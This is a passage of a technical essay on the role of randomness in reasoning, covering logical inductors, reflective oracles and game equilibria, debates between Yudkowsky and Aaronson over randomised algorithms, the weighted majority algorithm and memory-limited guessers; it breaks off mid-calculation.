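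Let P be any logical inductor, and let φ_n be the sentence "P's price for φ_n on day n is below 50 cents". As with Garrabrant's program, this price tends to 50 cents as n grows. Suppose it takes f(n) steps to calculate. We can build another inductor, P′, by the usual algorithm, but let its traders run for any time polynomial in f(n). These traders include all the efficient ones, so P′ is also a logical inductor. Some of them also have time to calculate P's price and check whether φ_n is true. So for large n, the price P′ gives φ_n on day n is close to a dollar if φ_n is true and close to zero if it is false.

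The average of the two prices is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. An efficient trader can tell from this price whether a sentence is true, without any difficult calculation. It can buy at about 75 cents, sell at about 25 cents, and make about 25 cents a share every time. If it waits for each sentence to settle before trading again, its risk stays limited. So the average is not a logical inductor, although P and P′ both are.

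A single inductor also learns to predict harder patterns as time passes. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if we take an ordinary logical inductor only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and renumber these as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, even traders that run in exponential time can't exploit the result. A pattern that takes exponential time to compute may look random to the inductor on day n, but it can't go on looking random on day 2^(2^n).

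Real coin flips, by contrast, are unpredictable however fast the predictor is, because nothing it could calculate determines the outcome. If P and P′ both receive the results of a fair coin, each inductor's price for tomorrow's flip tends to 50 cents, and so does the average.

This limits what a reasoner can do with randomness it generates itself. Let x be the first million outputs of Garrabrant's program. A short program can print x by running the inductor, so the incompressibility axiom for x is false, as it is for the output of any pseudorandom generator. Self-prediction can't complete the theory of light switches either, since no deterministic program can list a completion of that theory.

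Doing the opposite of a prediction also cannot help two identical copies of a reasoner output different bits, as giving each a coin would. Both copies calculate exactly the same price, so they do the opposite of the same prediction and output the same bit.

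## Why do reasoners that model each other need random answers?

A program that does the opposite of what a logical inductor predicts drives the price of a bet on "left" towards 50 cents, even though each day the program either outputs "left" or doesn't. A more powerful device that correctly answers questions about any program, including programs that consult the device itself, has to give some of its answers at random.

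### A question with no fixed answer

Let M be a program that queries the device about whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code in this way. The device is wrong if it always answers yes, because M then always outputs 0, and it is also wrong if it always answers no, because M then always outputs 1.

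Now suppose the device answers yes with probability q, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2, and the device should always answer yes. If q is above 1/2, it should always answer no. This leaves q = 1/2, which is consistent if we accept either answer when M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. With a threshold of 80% instead of 1/2, the only consistent device answers yes 20% of the time.

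Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a device that handles all such questions at once. A query consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is always yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is always no.
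- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

Each answer is independent of the others, even when a program repeats a question, so a program can use the query about M as a fair coin. If two identical copies of a reasoner want to output different bits, each can ask the oracle this query and output the answer. They succeed half the time.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 30% and no for every p above 50%. Its answer switches from yes to no at a single point, which can be anywhere between 30% and 50%, as if the oracle had divided the remaining 20% between the two outputs.

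### Why such an oracle exists

We can describe a candidate oracle with two infinite tables. The first gives the probability of yes for each query, and the second gives each program's probability of outputting 1. If a program's next step is a fair coin flip, its entry in the second table is the average of the entries for what it becomes after heads and after tails. If its next step is a query, its entry is the average of the entries for what it becomes after yes and after no, weighted by the oracle's probability of each answer. The second table therefore depends on the first, and the first depends on the second through the three rules. A reflective oracle is a pair of tables that satisfies both the averaging conditions and the three rules.

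For the program M, the rules turn any q below 1/2 into 1 and any q above 1/2 into 0. At q = 1/2, they allow any value from 0 to 1. The graph is a horizontal line at height 1 and another at height 0, joined by a vertical line at q = 1/2. A value of q is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, which happens halfway up the vertical line. If the oracle could not answer at random, only the two ends of the vertical line would remain, and the diagonal would pass between them without meeting the graph.

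Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a logical inductor's prices exist, doesn't allow jumps like this one, but Kakutani's generalisation does if every value in between is permitted at the jump. Fallenstein and colleagues use a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions because the tables have infinitely many entries.

Their proof gives no method for finding the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives one that works in the limit. At stage k, the method builds a table that assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes, in multiples of 1/2^k. It runs the programs for k steps to check that these probabilities have not yet broken a rule, then moves on to a finer table with one more query. If no finer table passes the check, it goes back to an earlier stage and tries a different table. Each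 entry converges, but no one can tell how close it is to its limit at any given time.

### Why coins cannot replace the oracle

A program can use a reflective oracle to generate fair coin flips. It could also use the oracle to complete Peano arithmetic, which it can't do with coin flips alone, so coin flips aren't enough to construct a reflective oracle.

As in the earlier proof about coins, completing PA only requires a 0-or-1 function f that disagrees with each program e run on its own code. To find f(e) with a reflective oracle, we ask whether this run outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and set f(e) to 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the run outputs 0 or 1, the oracle's answer is certain and correct. If it never halts, either value of f(e) works, so the answer can be random. A program that could imitate the oracle by flipping coins would therefore produce a completion of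 PA, but the probability of that is zero by Jockusch and Soare's theorem.

Conversely, a program can compute a suitable table from any completion of PA. This follows from Scott's theorem, because the procedure of Leike and colleagues eventually detects every table that breaks the rules. The program could then flip coins to produce the answers. Finding a reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as completing PA. Coins don't help find the probabilities in the table, though they can easily produce a yes with probability 20% once the table gives that figure.

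A reflective oracle is not necessarily a halting oracle. Suppose we change a program so that it outputs 1 if it halts, and ask whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the program never halts, the oracle may still answer yes. Leike and colleagues prove that no single method solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. But particular reflective oracles can be much more powerful. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the answers about programs that never halt can follow any pattern, so every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle.

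### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it determines whether ordinary programs halt, not whether programs that use a halting oracle do.

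With a reflective oracle, each player needs only one query. It asks about a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1)/2,

where the values are the player's chances of winning with each choice. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player chooses heads if the oracle answers yes to "above 1/2?", and tails otherwise. It never runs E, so the regress doesn't start.

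Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. If y is above 1/2, heads is better for the first player, so x = 1. But then tails is better for the second player, so y = 0, which contradicts y being above 1/2. Similar arguments exclude every case except x = y = 1/2. The players' choices are random because the oracle's answers are random, even though neither player flips a coin.

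The oracle's probabilities aren't always 1/2. Suppose the first player gets 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while the second still gets 1 whenever the choices differ. The first player is indifferent when y = (1 − y)/2, which means y = 1/3, and the second is indifferent when x = 1/2. The oracle must therefore answer yes to the second player's query a third of the time. This probability keeps the first player indifferent. The second player's own payoffs don't determine it, because that player does equally well with heads and tails.

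Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that players of this kind are in a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. The opponent here is part of the environment, whereas game theory usually treats players as a special kind of object, listed in the description of the game.

### Which equilibrium?

Many games have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a road without rules are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but in a third equilibrium each chooses a side at random. For every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads to it. The drivers must consult the same oracle to be sure of avoiding a collision, and they can still collide if that oracle leads to the random equilibrium.

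Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They suggest the assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. An agent that predicts its own behaviour also avoids the problem, since it only needs to agree with itself.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, raises a related difficulty for any oracle that publicly forecasts events. People act on the forecast, and many different forecasts might remain correct after they do, so self-consistency doesn't determine which one to announce. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the run that ruins it, while a forecast that it is safe keeps depositors calm.

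### Reasoners whose beliefs include each other

So far the players have known each other's programs, but players who start out ignorant of each other's strategies can also reach equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if Bayesian players repeat a known game forever, and each gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. This positive probability is called a grain of truth.

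The condition is hard to meet, because a Bayesian reasoner usually has to be more powerful than anything it considers possible. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, some strategies cooperate until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. If a player is unsure which of these strategies the opponent uses, the best response is also one of them. But if tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the possibilities, the best response may not be among them.

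Leike and colleagues found a much larger class, which contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin flips and a reflective oracle. The average of all these strategies, weighted by a prior, is also in the class, because a program with the oracle can compute it. The class also contains a best response to that average. To choose between two actions, a program could calculate their values more and more precisely, but if the values were equal, the calculation would never end. The oracle answers at random when there is a tie, so the program always finishes. The best strategies in this class are therefore often random, even though a deterministic strategy would do equally well.

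Wyeth and colleagues gave the first full proof that these players satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They also showed that, contrary to the 2016 paper, the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian. They extended the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number, and constructed an agent that predicts its own future moves instead of planning them.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related oracle. This oracle answers questions about the predictions of an idealised Bayesian reasoner that considers every program, including programs that contain copies of the reasoner.

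These results are compatible with a theorem by John Nachbar, one of the earlier theorems that seemed to rule out results like these. Nachbar showed that no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once in games such as matching pennies. The oracle class fails the condition that, for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always makes one of the random strategy's reasonably likely moves. One strategy in the oracle class asks the oracle, in round t, what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is a program on that list, so it disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

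Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that players randomise only if two actions have exactly equal value, and that tiny random changes to the payoffs almost surely destroy such ties. Without ties, the players act deterministically, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow changes by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make the two values exactly equal by slightly adjusting the players' beliefs through its answers about programs that may never halt. Their reply answers the objection but makes the result depend even more on a shared oracle.

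If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth isn't enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, one of whom repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the other always chooses heads. The first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3, and either could easily do better. But each starts out almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having each player draw a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. Players who do this make nearly best responses with a probability that tends to 1, even in an unknown game.

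### An oracle with a time limit

All these players have unlimited computing power, which *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a serious limitation. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes an oracle for bounded reasoners that has to be right only about programs that finish quickly.

A badly chosen time limit would require the oracle to be right about every computation that ever finishes. Suppose each query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about programs that run for at most n³ steps. A program could simulate a very long computation for n steps and, if it hadn't finished, query the oracle for what the same program would output with 2^n in place of n. Writing down 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so the program stays within its limit. Starting from 10, n would grow to 1,024 and then to 2^1024, a number with 309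 digits, and would eventually exceed the length of any computation that finishes.

Fixing one limit T for the whole chain solves this. The oracle then has to be right only about programs that run for at most T steps and ask only about programs that obey the same limit. There are then finitely many possible queries, and a program can compute the oracle.

The original argument that this oracle exists is only a sketch, but a theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues completes it if we cut off every program after T steps. They turn a finite set of n queries, whose programs consult the oracle at most B times each, into a game with n(2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium of the game gives a suitable oracle. For the single query about M, this takes three players:

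- The main player chooses yes or no, and its probability of yes becomes the oracle's.
- The copy player supplies the answer that M receives. The main player gets 1 for choosing yes if this answer makes M output 1, and nothing if it doesn't. It always gets 1/2 for choosing no.
- The third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the copy player, which forces the copy player to use the same probability as the main player.

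In every equilibrium, the main player answers yes with probability 1/2, as before. The method is too slow to use in practice because it needs at least one player for each of the roughly 2^1001 queries of up to 1,000 bits.

A program with a bounded reflective oracle could find out whether a formula is satisfiable by asking one question. Suppose the formula has 100 true-or-false variables. A random setting of the variables makes the formula true with probability zero if it is unsatisfiable and at least 2^−100 if it is satisfiable. The program asks the oracle whether this probability is above 2^−101. This threshold lies between the two cases, so the answer is never random and shows which case holds. Without the oracle, a program that tried random settings might need around 2^100 attempts.

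### A logical inductor built on the oracle

A sleeping expert is a predictor that makes forecasts only on certain occasions, much like a trader that bets on only some days. In *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, Chiang and Wyeth argue that the standard idealised predictor, which averages over all programs, can make only weak use of sleeping experts, and that a version with a reflective oracle does better. This suggests that reflective oracles and logical inductors are closely related. One can also build a kind of logical inductor from a bounded reflective oracle.

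The result is called an oracle inductor. Each day it outputs a random string of bits, which stand for the truth values of a list of sentences. The price of a sentence is the probability that the string makes it true. On day t, the algorithm works as follows:

- With probability 2^−(t+3), it outputs uniformly random bits. This small share of noise gives every string a positive probability, so that the algorithm can safely divide by these probabilities.
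- Otherwise, it draws a random program, which acts as a trader, and a random budget. The budget is one dollar with probability about 1/2, two dollars with probability about 1/4, and so on.
- It runs the program, which names a condition that the true string is supposed to meet, such as "φ or not ψ". If the program takes too long, might exceed its budget or names an impossible condition, the algorithm uses a condition that is always true.
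- It outputs a string drawn from its own distribution for that day, restricted to strings that meet the condition.

The last step is circular, since the distribution depends on itself, and this is why the algorithm needs the oracle. Suppose the program drawn says "φ" with probability 30%, "not φ" with probability 10%, and otherwise names a condition that is always true. Ignoring the noise, the price P of φ has to satisfy

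P = 0.3 + 0.6P,

so P is 0.75. The programs with no opinion leave the price where the others put it.

Traders may also flip coins. An ordinary trader must write out all its orders, which limits how many it can place. A trader here names one condition per run, but it can choose that condition at random from 2^100 possibilities, which spreads its bet over all of them.

### Translating the bets

In this market, a trader divides one dollar among the possible strings. If the true string is x, the trader gets back T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) is the amount it put on x and P(x) is the market's probability for x. A trader that copies the market always gets one dollar back.

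Suppose a share of φ costs 40 cents and a trader puts its whole dollar on φ. The trader gets back $2.50 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Buying 2.5 shares of φ in an ordinary logical inductor has the same effect. Selling one share of φ corresponds to putting 60 cents on "not φ" and copying the market with the other 40 cents. The trader then gains 40 cents if φ is false and loses 60 cents if it is true.

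We can translate any trade of a logical inductor in this way if the trader can't lose more than a dollar that day, even if every share it bought turns out worthless and every share it sold pays out. A program must also be able to compute the orders quickly, not just write them down.

The bets don't encourage traders to report their real probabilities. If a trader assigns φ a 70% probability when the price is 40 cents, it expects to get back 0.7/0.4 = $1.75 for each dollar it bets on φ, but only 0.3/0.6 = 50 cents for each dollar on "not φ". It maximises its expected return by betting everything on φ, just as it would if it were certain of φ.

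### What is proved and what is open

No trader that keeps within the time limit can exploit an oracle inductor. The proof, in *oracle induction proofs*, resembles the one for logical inductors in using copies of each trader with different budgets. Because the oracle's estimates are slightly inexact, a copy with a budget of $3 might lose more than that, but no more than $3.25. A "supertrader", like the trading firm in the original proof, combines all the copies and would exploit the market if any of them did.

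But the supertrader can't win much, because the market's distribution differs from the supertrader's only by the noise. Ignoring rounding errors, the supertrader gets back at most 1/(1 − 2^−(t+3)) dollars for each dollar it bets on day t. Its gain is at most 1/15 of a dollar on the first day, 1/31 on the second, 1/63 on the third, and less than 14 cents over all days.

Two conjectures appear to remain open. The first is that the theorems about conditioning a logical inductor, and about its average accuracy when results arrive in time, can be proved using only traders that never risk more than a dollar a day. The current proofs use traders that can lose more than that. If the conjecture is true, oracle inductors would have all the main properties of logical inductors.

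The second conjecture is that some traders from each kind of market would exploit the other kind. Some efficient ordinary trader would exploit an oracle inductor that is safe against all its own efficient traders, and some efficient coin-flipping trader would exploit a logical inductor.

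## What is the case against randomised belief?

The main argument against randomising is that a reasoner that has probabilities for everything relevant can never expect to do better by flipping a coin than by taking its best fixed option. In matching pennies, for example, a player who uses a reflective oracle ends up choosing at random, but always choosing heads would win just as often against the same opponent.

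### An average is never better than its best part

Icard's driver at the empty intersection puts the chance of a hidden patrol officer at 0.1. Suppose a fine would cost her 20 units and stopping would cost 1.1 units in time and wear on the car. Driving through then costs 0.1 × 20 = 2 units on average. If she lets a fair coin decide, her average cost is halfway between 2 and 1.1, or 1.55. A coin biased towards stopping would bring the average closer to 1.1, but never below it.

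Icard gives the general form. Let p(s) be the probability of a state of the world s, U(a, s) the value of action a in that state, and δ(a) the probability that the coin selects a. The expected value of the random choice is

Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) × (expected value of a).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the actions' values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The coin can at best tie with the best action, and only if every action it might select is equally good. Zollman describes the same result in terms of information. Someone who strictly preferred the coin would prefer to know less about their own action than they could, and standard decision theory never recommends making an effort to be ignorant.

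The argument needs several assumptions:

- The reasoner has a probability for each state of the world.
- The state doesn't depend on the reasoner's choice, or on whether it uses a coin.
- An action is worth the same whether or not a coin selected it.
- The reasoner can carry out every fixed option that the coin might select, which a limited memory can prevent.

The argument doesn't apply to a forecaster who has to stay calibrated whatever the weather turns out to be, because the forecaster has no probabilities for the weather, and the weather may depend on the forecaster's method.

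Zollman shows what can happen if we drop only the first assumption. A traveller can book a short trip with a tight connection or a longer, safer one. She knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, while the long trip is worth 0.3 without a delay (she will regret the wasted hours) and 0.8 with one. One rule ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the whole range. The short trip scores 0.3, the long trip 0.4, and choosing between them with a fair coin 0.475, so by this rule she should flip the coin. But if the coin selects the short trip, she has an option that scores 0.3 and wishes she had booked the long one.

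### Guesses and probabilities

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lawful Uncertainty*, applies the argument to a well-known psychological experiment. Participants predicted the colour of each card in a random sequence that was 70% blue and 30% red. They tended to guess blue about 70% of the time and red about 30%. Someone who guesses like this is right when the card and the guess are both blue or both red, which has a probability of

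0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

When 70% of the cards are blue, guessing blue every time is right 70% of the time. People mixed their guesses even when they were paid to be right. In one version with a thousand trials and a nickel for each correct prediction, participants chose the more common outcome only 76% of the time. With 70% blue cards, that would earn about $30, while guessing blue every time would earn about $35.

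The participants may have been looking for a pattern, but *Lawful Uncertainty* points out that they didn't have to bet on their hunches to test them. They could have bet on blue every time and noted whether the hunches came true.

One reader objected that a player who badly wants a near-perfect score should sometimes guess red. This can be right. If exactly seven of ten cards are blue, and only ten correct guesses win the prize, always guessing blue is certain to lose, while guessing red for three cards wins with probability 1/120. But the player still doesn't need a coin, since guessing red for the first three cards wins just as often as choosing three positions at random.

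A reasoner that can state a probability has even less use for a coin. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of the event is 0.7, the expected losses are:

| Probability held | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 |
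| 0.8 | 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22 |

The expected loss from holding q is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so randomising around 0.7 adds the variance of the draw to the expected loss. A reasoner that flips a coin to choose between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore expects a loss of 0.22, which is 0.01 more than if it held 0.7.

This result is stronger than the one about actions. If the driver's two options were equally good, choosing by coin would do her no harm. But choosing at random between the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 is a mistake even when they are equally good, because the reasoner could have held 0.7 instead.

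### Jaynes's maxim

In a 2003 book that Icard quotes, the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the stronger claim that for every randomised way of doing something, there is a non-random way that gets better results from the same data, "but requires more thinking". The argument about averages shows only that some non-random method is at least as good, and it gives no way to find that method.

Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) tries to explain why the non-random method should usually be better. Suppose a lock's combination is four numbers, each with 20 possible values, which gives 160,000 combinations. A program that tries 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. Choosing a combination at random each time is much better, and opens the lock after 160,000 tries on average. But trying every combination in order takes only about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.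 After 160,000 random tries, there is still a 37% chance that the lock is closed.

The coin helps the first program only because that program is worse than random. We can see this only if we know that the combination stays the same, so a failed attempt is not worth repeating. (If the combination changed every second, 0-0-0-0 would be as good a guess as any.) But if we know that, we can avoid all repeats, which the random program doesn't do. Yudkowsky's general principle is that any knowledge we use to recognise a fixed method as unusually bad should also help us design a better fixed method.

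Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns belief directly. A learning program trained on 70 blue cards and 30 red ones adjusts too much to each card and predicts blue with 90% probability. Its programmer mixes randomly coloured cards into the data until the prediction falls to 70%. But if the cards come in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the noise may hide it. It would be better to make the program adjust less to each card and leave the data alone.

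Yudkowsky allows exceptions for intelligent opponents and for when using all our knowledge would take more computation than it is worth. The second exception applies to many cases, and Jaynes's maxim also includes the proviso that the non-random method requires more thinking.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, has a research programme in the spirit of the maxim. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a program whose output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Estimating the chance of catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 random inputs. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate the chance of each one separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results. ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of a program's structure, a method that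 doesn't sample can always do as well as sampling in the same running time. It reported solutions only for some special cases.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Some theorems appear to contradict Yudkowsky's principle. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Yudkowsky, 2008) examines one about combining n experts' yes-or-no answers to a series of questions. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's algorithm starts each expert with a weight of 1. For each question, it chooses the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

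Suppose the best expert makes m mistakes and the algorithm makes M. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer and is halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes it is at most n(3/4)^M. The best expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, so

(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

The randomised version keeps the same weights but answers yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes. If a fraction F of the weight is wrong on some question, the chance of a mistake is F, and the total weight is multiplied by 1 − F/2. Since 1 − F/2 is at most e^(−F/2), the total after all the questions is at most n·e^(−M/2), where M is now the expected number of mistakes. Comparing this with the best expert's weight gives

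M ≤ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

If the best of 16 experts makes 100 mistakes, the deterministic version may make up to 250, while the randomised version makes at most about 145 on average.

This is puzzling, because the randomised version behaves like the people who guessed red for 30% of the cards. Exploration can't explain the gain, since both versions see the same outcomes and adjust the weights in the same way whatever they answer. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the bounds describe the worst possible sequence of questions. For the deterministic version, that is a sequence in which slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer each time, so the algorithm always makes a mistake but learns as little as possible from it. On that sequence, the randomised version is wrong only about half the time. The improved bound would no longer hold if whoever chose the questions had a copy of the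 coin flips.

Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the deterministic version would do better on ordinary problems, provided that some of the experts are better than chance. A reader simulated both versions with independent experts and found that the deterministic one did do better, and that both made far fewer mistakes than the bounds allow. The bounds can be useless. A commenter on *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm* considered two experts who always disagree, one of whom is right 59 times out of 100. The deterministic bound then allows 101 mistakes in 100 answers, and the randomised bound allows about 58, which is more than we would expect from blind guessing.

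Yudkowsky also argued that a smaller upper bound proves little, because someone might later find a better proof for the deterministic version. But no proof could close this gap. Suppose one expert always says yes, the other always says no, and the correct answer is always the opposite of the deterministic algorithm's. The algorithm is wrong every time, while one of the experts is wrong at most half the time. So no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than twice the best expert's mistakes. The randomised one guarantees at most about 1.39 times the best expert's mistakes, plus a fixed amount, as long as the adversary can't foresee its coin flips.

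The randomised version's advantage doesn't support randomised belief, though, because the algorithm's beliefs are its weights, and these are the same in both versions. The coin only turns the weights into the yes-or-no answer that the rules require. If the algorithm could answer "three quarters yes", and lose a quarter of a point when the correct answer was yes and three quarters of a point when it was no, it would lose exactly as much without a coin as the randomised version loses on average.

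### Ignorance or an adversary?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He agreed that coins never help if the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, for the reason Icard gives. But he argued that they can help if we want a guarantee for every input.

In his example, exactly a quarter of a string of n bits are ones, all in either the left half or the right half. The task is to determine which half by looking at as few bits as possible. For any deterministic method, some strings require looking at n/4 zeros before the answer is settled, so a million-bit string may take 250,001 looks. A method that looks at random positions has a one-in-four chance of finding a one each time, so it needs about four looks on average, whatever the string. Finding a one settles the answer with certainty.

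Aaronson compared each method on its worst string and averaged only over the randomised method's own coin flips. Some readers mistakenly complained that he was comparing a worst case with an average. On a randomly chosen string, a deterministic method that alternates between the halves also needs only a few looks. The difference appears when someone who knows the method chooses the string.

Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but suggested replacing the phrase "in the worst case" with a description he considered more accurate, that the environment is a hostile superintelligence that can read everything in your mind except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that theoretical computer scientists make this assumption, and called their subject "mathematicized paranoia". They make it because they don't know which inputs the world will supply, not because they believe the world is hostile. A guarantee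 for every input means they don't have to guess.

Yudkowsky answered that once you know your probability distribution, you should use it instead of preparing for the worst. A commenter in the same thread called this "an enormous 'once'", because programmers usually have only a vague idea of the inputs their programs will receive.

*The Power of Noise* (2014) takes Aaronson's side and treats the dispute as being about whether we should always reason from a prior. Its best argument comes from software design. Programmers build large programs from reusable parts, and a part that works for every input can be used anywhere. If a part works only for a certain distribution of inputs, everything that uses it has to meet that requirement, and nobody can check from a single input whether the requirement is met.

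Bad inputs can also be common without an adversary. The sorting method quicksort picks one item from a list, separates the items that belong before it from those that belong after it, and repeats this on each part. If it always picks the first item, its worst case is a list already in order, which programs often produce. A sorted list of a million different items then takes about 500 billion comparisons. If it picks at random, it needs about 25 million on average.

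The essay credits Peter de Blanc and Wei Dai with a more general form of this point, which uses Kolmogorov complexity. A short deterministic program has a worst input with a short description, namely "the worst input of this size for this program". A reasoner whose prior favours simple inputs has to give that input a noticeable probability. The argument about averages still applies, because some fixed sequence of flips, written into the program in advance, would do as well as fresh flips. But if that sequence had a short description, so would the program and its worst input. The sequence therefore has to be incompressible, and the practical way to get one is to flip a coin.

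Yudkowsky is right that a reasoner with a definite prior doesn't need random bits, but as Aaronson points out, a reasoner often has no prior it can rely on. They still disagree about how often a reasoner should act as if it had a reliable prior.

### When there is no more time to think

Icard grants the whole Bayesian argument but replies that a reasoner with limited time eventually has to stop deliberating and take the option that looks best at that point, which may involve tossing a coin. A footballer about to take a penalty may not have time to work out which way the goalkeeper will dive. If he chooses a side with a fair coin, he has an even chance of avoiding the goalkeeper, and he may know of no other method that guarantees as much. An hour's thought would have led to a better, non-random choice, but this is no objection to using the coin when he has to kick before he can work that choice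 out.

This also permits some beliefs that depend on coins. Suppose a reasoner wants to know what fraction of a country's population has red hair. It could study genetics, migration and old surveys, or look at about 660 people chosen at random, which would bring its estimate within five percentage points with 99% probability, however large the country is. Two reasoners who do this will usually get slightly different estimates because their coins selected different people. But the coins only determine what evidence each reasoner sees. Adding more randomness to the estimate after seeing the evidence would make it worse, as it did with 0.6 and 0.8.

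Icard calls this rationale banal but unassailable. The rationale doesn't refute Jaynes, who had already said that the better method takes more thinking, but it does mean that the maxim gives little guidance to a bounded reasoner, which has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra thinking.

### The same dispute about experiments

Statisticians have long disagreed in a similar way about whether to assign patients to treatments at random. Icard illustrates the Bayesian objection with an experimenter who has four patients and is certain that only one trait, apart from the treatment, could affect the result. Two of the patients have the trait, so the best design puts one of them in each group. If the experimenter instead picks two of the four at random for the treatment, both patients with the trait have a one-in-three chance of ending up in the same group, and the experiment then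 can't separate the effect of the trait from that of the treatment.

The example depends on the experimenter's certainty. Ronald Fisher, who championed randomised experiments in the 1930s, argued that nobody can list every difference between patients that might matter. When there are many patients, random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely in any one of these differences, including those nobody has thought of. *The Power of Noise* adds that people often run experiments because they know little about the subject, so a method that needs a good model of every other influence requires them to know too much in advance. Both sides agree that experimenters should balance the traits they do know about.

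Bayesians have less objection to randomising when the aim is to convince someone else. A regulator who knows that the experimenter hand-picked the patients for each group may reject the result, suspecting that the assignment favours the treatment. The outcome then depends partly on how the experimenter chose the assignment, so the argument about averages no longer applies.

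## When do random bits help a reasoner with little memory or time?

A reasoner that runs out of time to think may have to decide by flipping a coin. Icard gives a second reason to randomise, which applies even to a reasoner that had unlimited time to choose its method. If the method has to run with little memory, a random one can do better than every fixed one.

### Two coins and two memory states

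The simplest case is Icard's guesser, whose only memory is its current guess about whether a coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. Call its two memory states "99" and "90", and suppose the two coins are equally likely. Without random bits, it stays in "99" until the first tails and in "90" ever after. After n flips, its guess is right with probability

½ × (0.99^n + 1 − 0.9^n).

This is 85% after 25 flips, when the 90% coin has probably landed tails at least once and the 99% coin probably hasn't. It falls to 68% after 100 flips, 57% after 200 and 50% after 500, because by then even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails at least once.

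Icard writes that after 500 flips every fixed two-state machine is barely better than chance. In the long run, no such machine does better than one that guesses "99" after heads and "90" after tails, which is right (0.99 + 0.1)/2 = 54.5% of the time, however long it runs.

Now let the guesser return from "90" to "99" with a small probability r whenever it sees heads. In the long run, it must leave each state as often as it enters it. Let a be the fraction of time it spends in "99" and b the fraction in "90". Then

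For the 99% coin, a × 0.01 = b × 0.99r, so a/b = 99r. For the 90% coin, a × 0.1 = b × 0.9r, so a/b = 9r.

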